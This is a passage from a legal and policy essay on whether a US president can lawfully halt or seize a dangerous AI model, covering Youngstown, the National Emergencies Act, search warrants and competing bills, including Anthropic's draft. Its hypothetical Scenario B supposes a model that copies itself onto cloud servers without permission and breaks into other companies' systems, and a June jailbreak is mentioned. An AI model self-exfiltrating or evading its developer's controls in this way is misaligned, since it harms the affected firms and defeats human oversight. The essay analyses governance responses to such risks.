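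*Youngstown* restricts presidents less than its result suggests. The encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that only Black and Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Justice Harold Burton left open the case of "an imminent invasion or threatened attack." Clark went further and thought the president's power depended on how grave the situation was, unless Congress had laid down a procedure, which the president then had to follow. Together with the three dissenters, that makes five of the nine justices who either accepted an emergency power or left room for one.

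An older precedent is the Court's 1863 decision upholding President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, which he had ordered in April 1861 while Congress was away. In 1890 the Court also accepted that a president could assign a marshal to protect a Supreme Court justice without a statute saying so. Chief Justice Fred Vinson noted in his dissent in the steel case that the government had submitted sworn statements from the defense secretary and other officials about how badly the military needed steel, and that nobody had contradicted them.

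Clark's test helps a president who orders a halt, because Congress has provided no procedure for stopping an AI model, but not one who takes over the laboratory, because Congress has provided a procedure for seizing plants. The older precedents also apply more narrowly than they appear to. Lincoln faced an open rebellion, and Congress approved his actions when it returned. By contrast, the government in Scenario B has no evidence of its own and relies on one worried employee, while the company's executives would swear that everything was under control.

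A judge would probably let a halt of two or three days stand if officials could show that the model had broken into other firms' systems. The government's case would weaken every week after that, as Congress had time to act and engineers had time to find out what had happened. A judge would be much less likely to defer to the government in Scenario C, where there has been no damage and the president has weeks to decide.

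### The hours before a court rules

Truman took the mills on the night of April 8. The next day a judge refused the companies' request for an immediate order returning them. A different judge ruled against Truman on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. By the time the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful on June 2, the government had held the mills for most of eight weeks. Even a much faster court would be too slow to affect the first weekend of Scenario B.

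Much would therefore depend on whether people obeyed. The two cloud providers would probably not need an order. They own the machines, a program has copied itself onto them without permission, and a phone call from the White House would give the providers a good reason to switch them off. The developer's own data center is the hard case.

Defying an order that rests on no statute is not a crime in itself, unlike defying one under IEEPA or the DPA, so the company's lawyers might advise it to wait. The president would then have to decide whether to send federal agents to the building. Sending soldiers would raise another problem because, as Jackson mentioned in 1952, Congress has forbidden presidents to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or a statute expressly allows it. The company's safety team already wants everything switched off, so the person with access to the controls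 might do it before the agents arrived.

Officials could also ask a judge for a search warrant, which would need no emergency power. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, and prosecutors might struggle to say who had committed one if the model had acted by itself, but they could reasonably start with break-ins at other companies. A judge can approve a warrant within hours. If the company sued, a president who had gone to a judge first would be in a far better position than Truman was.

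A court can reverse some orders more easily than others. Engineers can usually restart a paused training run from a saved copy, so a mistaken three-day halt delays the company by about three days and costs it some money. If officials delete every copy of the weights, the company can't get its model back by winning in court, and investigators lose their best evidence of what the model was doing.

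## Whether the president alone should make the finding

When the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, it limited what a president can do under IEEPA after declaring an emergency, but it left the president to decide whether one exists. For AI emergencies, Congress could require a second opinion, make the president's decision expire sooner, or give the decision to someone else.

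### The case for the president

A president can act fast because declaring an emergency requires no hearing or vote. In Scenario B, the model might have copied itself onto many more machines by Monday. If two officials had to agree before the government could act, either one could in effect veto action by delaying.

That is a good reason to let someone act before anyone else has checked the facts, but not a reason to skip the check afterward. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can start emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. The president also isn't always the fastest official. The health secretary acted on Covid-19 six weeks before Trump did, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick got Anthropic's models taken offline in one evening.

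Presidents also see secret intelligence. In Scenario A, few people outside the executive branch could judge the intercept that revealed the theft, although judges on the surveillance court routinely read secret evidence. The president's advantage depends on the kind of danger. American spies may be the first to learn of a foreign theft, but when a model misbehaves inside an American company, as in Scenario B, the company has the evidence.

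Another argument for leaving the finding to the president alone is accountability. Voters know who the president is, whereas if an outside evaluator, a cabinet department and a judge shared the decision, each could blame the others after a disaster. This argument has considerable force, since an evaluator never faces an election and a federal judge serves for life. But voters can judge a decision only if they know about it and know something of the reasons. The act requires a president to publish a declaration but not the evidence for it, and a president who decides against declaring an emergency doesn't have to publish anything. Accountability to voters is also weaker in a president's second term, because the president can't run again.

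### The case against

The National Emergencies Act sets no technical standard, and defenders of presidential discretion can fairly argue that nobody has a reliable one. Computing thresholds go out of date, and developers could train their models to pass any test named in the statute. These are good reasons not to write a technical standard into the law, but Congress could still require the president to ask the government's own testers for an opinion and publish at least a summary of it. The president could still overrule them.

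Discretion also leaves room for pretext, and even judges can disagree about officials' motives, as they did over Anthropic's supply chain designation. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quotes a critic who thinks executive approval of models would be "ripe for abuse no matter the administration." Defenders of presidential discretion can reply that courts exist to catch abuse, and that other people have motives too. For example, an evaluator who hopes for repeat business from an AI company has a reason to find nothing wrong. Both points are true, but courts are slow, and Anthropic began losing business before it got its injunction.

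The government also has a conflict of interest. It buys models from the companies it would be judging and argues with them over terms, and in Scenario C it would compete with one of them for the same computing power. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* gives an example from June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The administration's policy did not formally require Anthropic to wait for approval, but common sense suggested more caution because the company was still in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. A company on good terms with the Pentagon might expect leniency, which is just as worrying if its model is the dangerous one.

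Governments often regulate their own suppliers. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies Boeing's airliners while the Air Force buys Boeing's tankers, and few people object. But the FAA has its own engineers and published rules, and it isn't run by the generals who want the tankers. With an emergency declaration, the president makes the finding and also commands the military, which is the customer.

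Declared emergencies also tend to outlast their causes, as the Iran emergency of 1979 has. If the danger from AI does last for decades, as a defender might say it could, Congress has time to pass a law about it. Somin writes that emergency powers are meant for extraordinary and unexpected crises, and that presidents have tried to turn them into "blank checks."

Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI itself could make this worse. His lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes a scenario in which a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, banks or water treatment plants. Within hours, the president invokes IEEPA, the DPA and inherent constitutional authority, and AI systems begin to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, so it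 is still in place when the next emergency begins.

Rozenshtein thinks emergency powers used to have a natural limit because real emergencies were rare and ended. He expects AI to remove that limit by giving adversaries a permanent ability to attack at scale, which would justify permanent powers. This legal history is a little too neat, since he notes that more than 40 national emergencies were in force, so presidents had made emergencies permanent well before AI. He also says that courts defer "almost automatically" in national security emergencies, but four months later the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had used as one example of presidential power.

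He is more convincing about what the government could do. Many old emergencies do little harm because the government has limited staff to enforce them. If software can monitor every transaction, an emergency order from years ago could still affect everyone every day, with almost no staff needed to enforce it.

Rozenshtein adds that the president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. The president would still sign the finding but might not be able to explain it, and a judge could not question the AI system as they could a human analyst. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this kind of problem a "double black box," because nobody can fully explain the AI system and the security agency that uses it won't discuss it.

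### When a president does not declare an emergency

Most proposals to reform emergency powers are about presidents who declare emergencies too readily. Presidents might instead hold back because the evidence is weak or because a declaration would help an enemy. They might also hold back because they fear a market crash, are friendly with an AI company, or have already publicly called the danger a hoax.

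Congress can't easily overcome a president's refusal to declare an emergency. It could pass its own law, but the president could veto it, and 34 senators could sustain that veto, just as they could sustain a veto of a measure ending a declared emergency. A court probably wouldn't help either, because the act authorizes the president to declare an emergency but doesn't require it. A refusal would matter more if more powers depended on a declaration, as some DPA powers would under H.R. 7688.

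The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, show how hard it is to judge a decision not to declare an emergency. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the administration knew before it said anything.

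The formal response was a December 2 advisory in which the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and does not share the newly found weaknesses. The advisory, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), described the discoveries and the older worry about quantum computers together as "a significant threat." Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the advisory came shortly before a January 1 deadline in the NSA's existing timetable. Eight large technology companies backed the advice.

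The same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts had trouble working out how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged, and by Saturday a US official was telling reporters that nobody needed to hoard food. The White House also circulated a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the administration's AI task force. Caputo and colleagues report no emergency declaration and no order requiring a private company to change its encryption. On December 6, faster migration was still a recommendation from the companies, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

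An advisory may well have been the right choice. The government could have drafted a finding of a foreign threat, since the NSA warned in its notice that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The 2015 cyber emergency was also in force. But IEEPA covers dealings in foreign-linked property, so the president couldn't have used it to make an American bank replace its encryption. A declaration might have caused more alarm without giving the government a useful power. Shutting down the models wouldn't have helped either, because the flaws in the mathematics would remain and a foreign laboratory could find them too.

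Still, nobody outside the government can check that judgment. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret, although it did issue a warning in this case. If the flaws had immediately endangered ordinary bank accounts and the president had decided to ignore them, the public record before December 2 might have looked the same.

It is also odd that one reported jailbreak led to a binding order in June, while a later discovery affecting cryptography in current use led to advice. There are sensible explanations, including that both companies cooperated in the later case and neither had released the models. But no written standard connects the two decisions, so the public has to take the explanations on trust.

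Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a decision. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not avoid deciding whether greenhouse gases endanger the public by citing policy reasons outside the statute. The Court didn't order the agency to find a danger, only to base its decision on the statute. A similar AI provision could let an evaluator or a company's safety staff report a danger and require a named official to act or refuse in writing. It would need a deadline measured in hours, since the EPA took more than two years after the ruling to make its finding. The duty should fall on a department head, because courts are reluctant to give orders to a president.

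Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes an earlier model bill that would have gone further by creating a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with its own emergency powers to deal with imminent AI threats. Such an agency could act while the White House hesitated, and its staff would know the subject. But if the president could fire the agency's head, a determined president could still stop it from acting, and if not, the emergency powers would belong to someone voters can't remove.

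### Three alternatives

Several current proposals would change who makes the finding or how long it lasts.

H.R. 3908 would require Congress to approve an emergency within 20 session days. Today a president can veto a resolution to end an emergency, and needs the support of one-third of one house to sustain the veto. Under the bill, the president would need a majority of both houses to keep the emergency going.

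A divided Congress might let a declaration lapse during a real emergency, but Congress can act quickly when it believes in the danger. Within three days of the September 11 attacks, it authorized force against those behind them. A bigger weakness is that the deadline is counted in session days, so a recess would extend it. The House also showed during the tariff fight that it can declare that days don't count. A deadline in calendar days, fixed in the statute, would be safer.

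Under Amodei's proposal, which Anthropic published in June 2026 shortly before Lutnick's letter, outside assessors would test AI models, and the government could use the results to keep a dangerous one off the market (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Anthropic wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous (Quartz, 2026). The outside tests would supply the technical judgment that the National Emergencies Act lacks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in who made that judgment, since it was already in court with the Pentagon.

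By the fall Anthropic was circulating those ideas as a draft bill. *Politico* published the draft on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft is visibly unfinished, with an empty findings section and three possible titles (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington.

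The court could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

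| | Who makes the finding | Standard | How long it lasts | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act today | The president | None in the act, though other statutes may add one | A year, renewable without limit | The president, or Congress by a law that can survive a veto |
| H.R. 3908 | The president, then Congress | Same as today | 20 session days unless Congress approves | The president, or either house by withholding approval |
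| Anthropic's June proposal | The government, using outside assessments | Dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards | Left for legislation | Left for legislation |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 45 days at first | The court, and presumably a court of appeals |

The draft angered many who might have been expected to support it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company known for safety suddenly on the defensive. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that advocates argued the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

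*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the objections in detail. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Calvin points out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. This objection is weaker than it sounds because a judge weighing harms would already have found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The wording still makes it easier for a judge to find the risk and then refuse the order, but it would be simple to fix.

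The evaluators are a more serious problem. They would register with Commerce and could certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that two House members introduced in July, would require evaluators to be licensed and meet standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The government would rely on evaluators for much of its information, so a bad one could keep a case from reaching the court.

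The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. This matters most when the federal government does nothing, because a state might then be the only government willing to act. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used." He compared the procedure to urgent action on workplace safety and chemicals, and promised clearer language on what states could do. He also said the bill would leave the government's other national security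 powers and export controls in place.

Mowshowitz objects that officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He reasons that workplace dangers are ordinary risks that a court can weigh against benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent. He points out that officials already take models down this way, as they did with Fable 5, but without a formal procedure or a quick way to challenge the order. He accepts that officials could abuse this power, especially by threatening to use it.

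Mowshowitz is right about a model that is already spreading. Cimino has the better case when nothing has happened yet and the government wants to stop a release, because a week of argument would then do little harm. A law could treat the two situations differently. Cimino assures readers that the government would keep export controls as a faster tool, but an official who expected to lose in court could use them instead by sending another letter like Lutnick's.

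### Scenario B on a 24-hour clock

Suppose the worried employee reaches the White House at 9 a.m. on Saturday.

Under today's law, officials could call both cloud providers by noon, and the providers would probably find and remove the copies. Those calls would do more than an emergency declaration. The president could declare an emergency by 3 p.m. but would still need a statute that covers the developer's own data center, and lawyers would probably not find one unless the model had attacked the power grid. The FBI might have a search warrant by Sunday morning if prosecutors could show evidence of a crime.

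H.R. 3908 would not change the first 24 hours. It would not slow the president down or supply the missing power, and its deadline would fall weeks after the crisis had ended, whatever the outcome.

**Anthropic's June proposal.** A law that covered only deployment might miss this model, because the company uses it internally and hasn't released it. If the law did cover internal use, the speed of an opinion would depend largely on the evaluators. A team that already had access and knew the model could read the logs on Saturday afternoon and give an opinion that evening. A new team might spend the whole day getting passwords and signing confidentiality agreements.

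Anthropic's draft bill covers a model that evades its developer's controls, and the bill's reference to "use" probably includes internal use. But its reporting deadlines would help little because the company would have days to report an incident. An evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, three times as long as the 24-hour clock.

Commerce could start from the employee's account and file by Saturday night, but its lawyers would need evidence of more than 50 likely deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Break-ins at a few software companies might not be enough, while access to a hospital network or a payment system would make the case much easier to prove. The executives would swear that they had contained the model, and the judge would owe the government no deference. A very quick judge could rule by 9 a.m. on Sunday, but a hearing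 on Monday seems more likely.

Congress could combine the better parts of these proposals. The commerce secretary or the president could sign a finding that named the evidence, then order a company to stop running a model for up to 72 hours. Only a judge could extend the halt, and the company would have to keep the weights intact. In Scenario B, the secretary could speak to the employee and the cloud providers in the morning and sign the order by 1 p.m. If the executives turned out to be right, they would lose three days of work.

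A three-day order can be expensive just before a product launch, so an official could still threaten one to win a contract dispute. Barring a second order on the same facts would limit this, as would letting a judge lift the first one early. If the secretary declined to act, the same law could require a signed refusal within 24 hours, with copies to the employee and the leaders of both parties in Congress. Even if the refusal was wrong, Congress would then know about the model and who had decided to leave it running.
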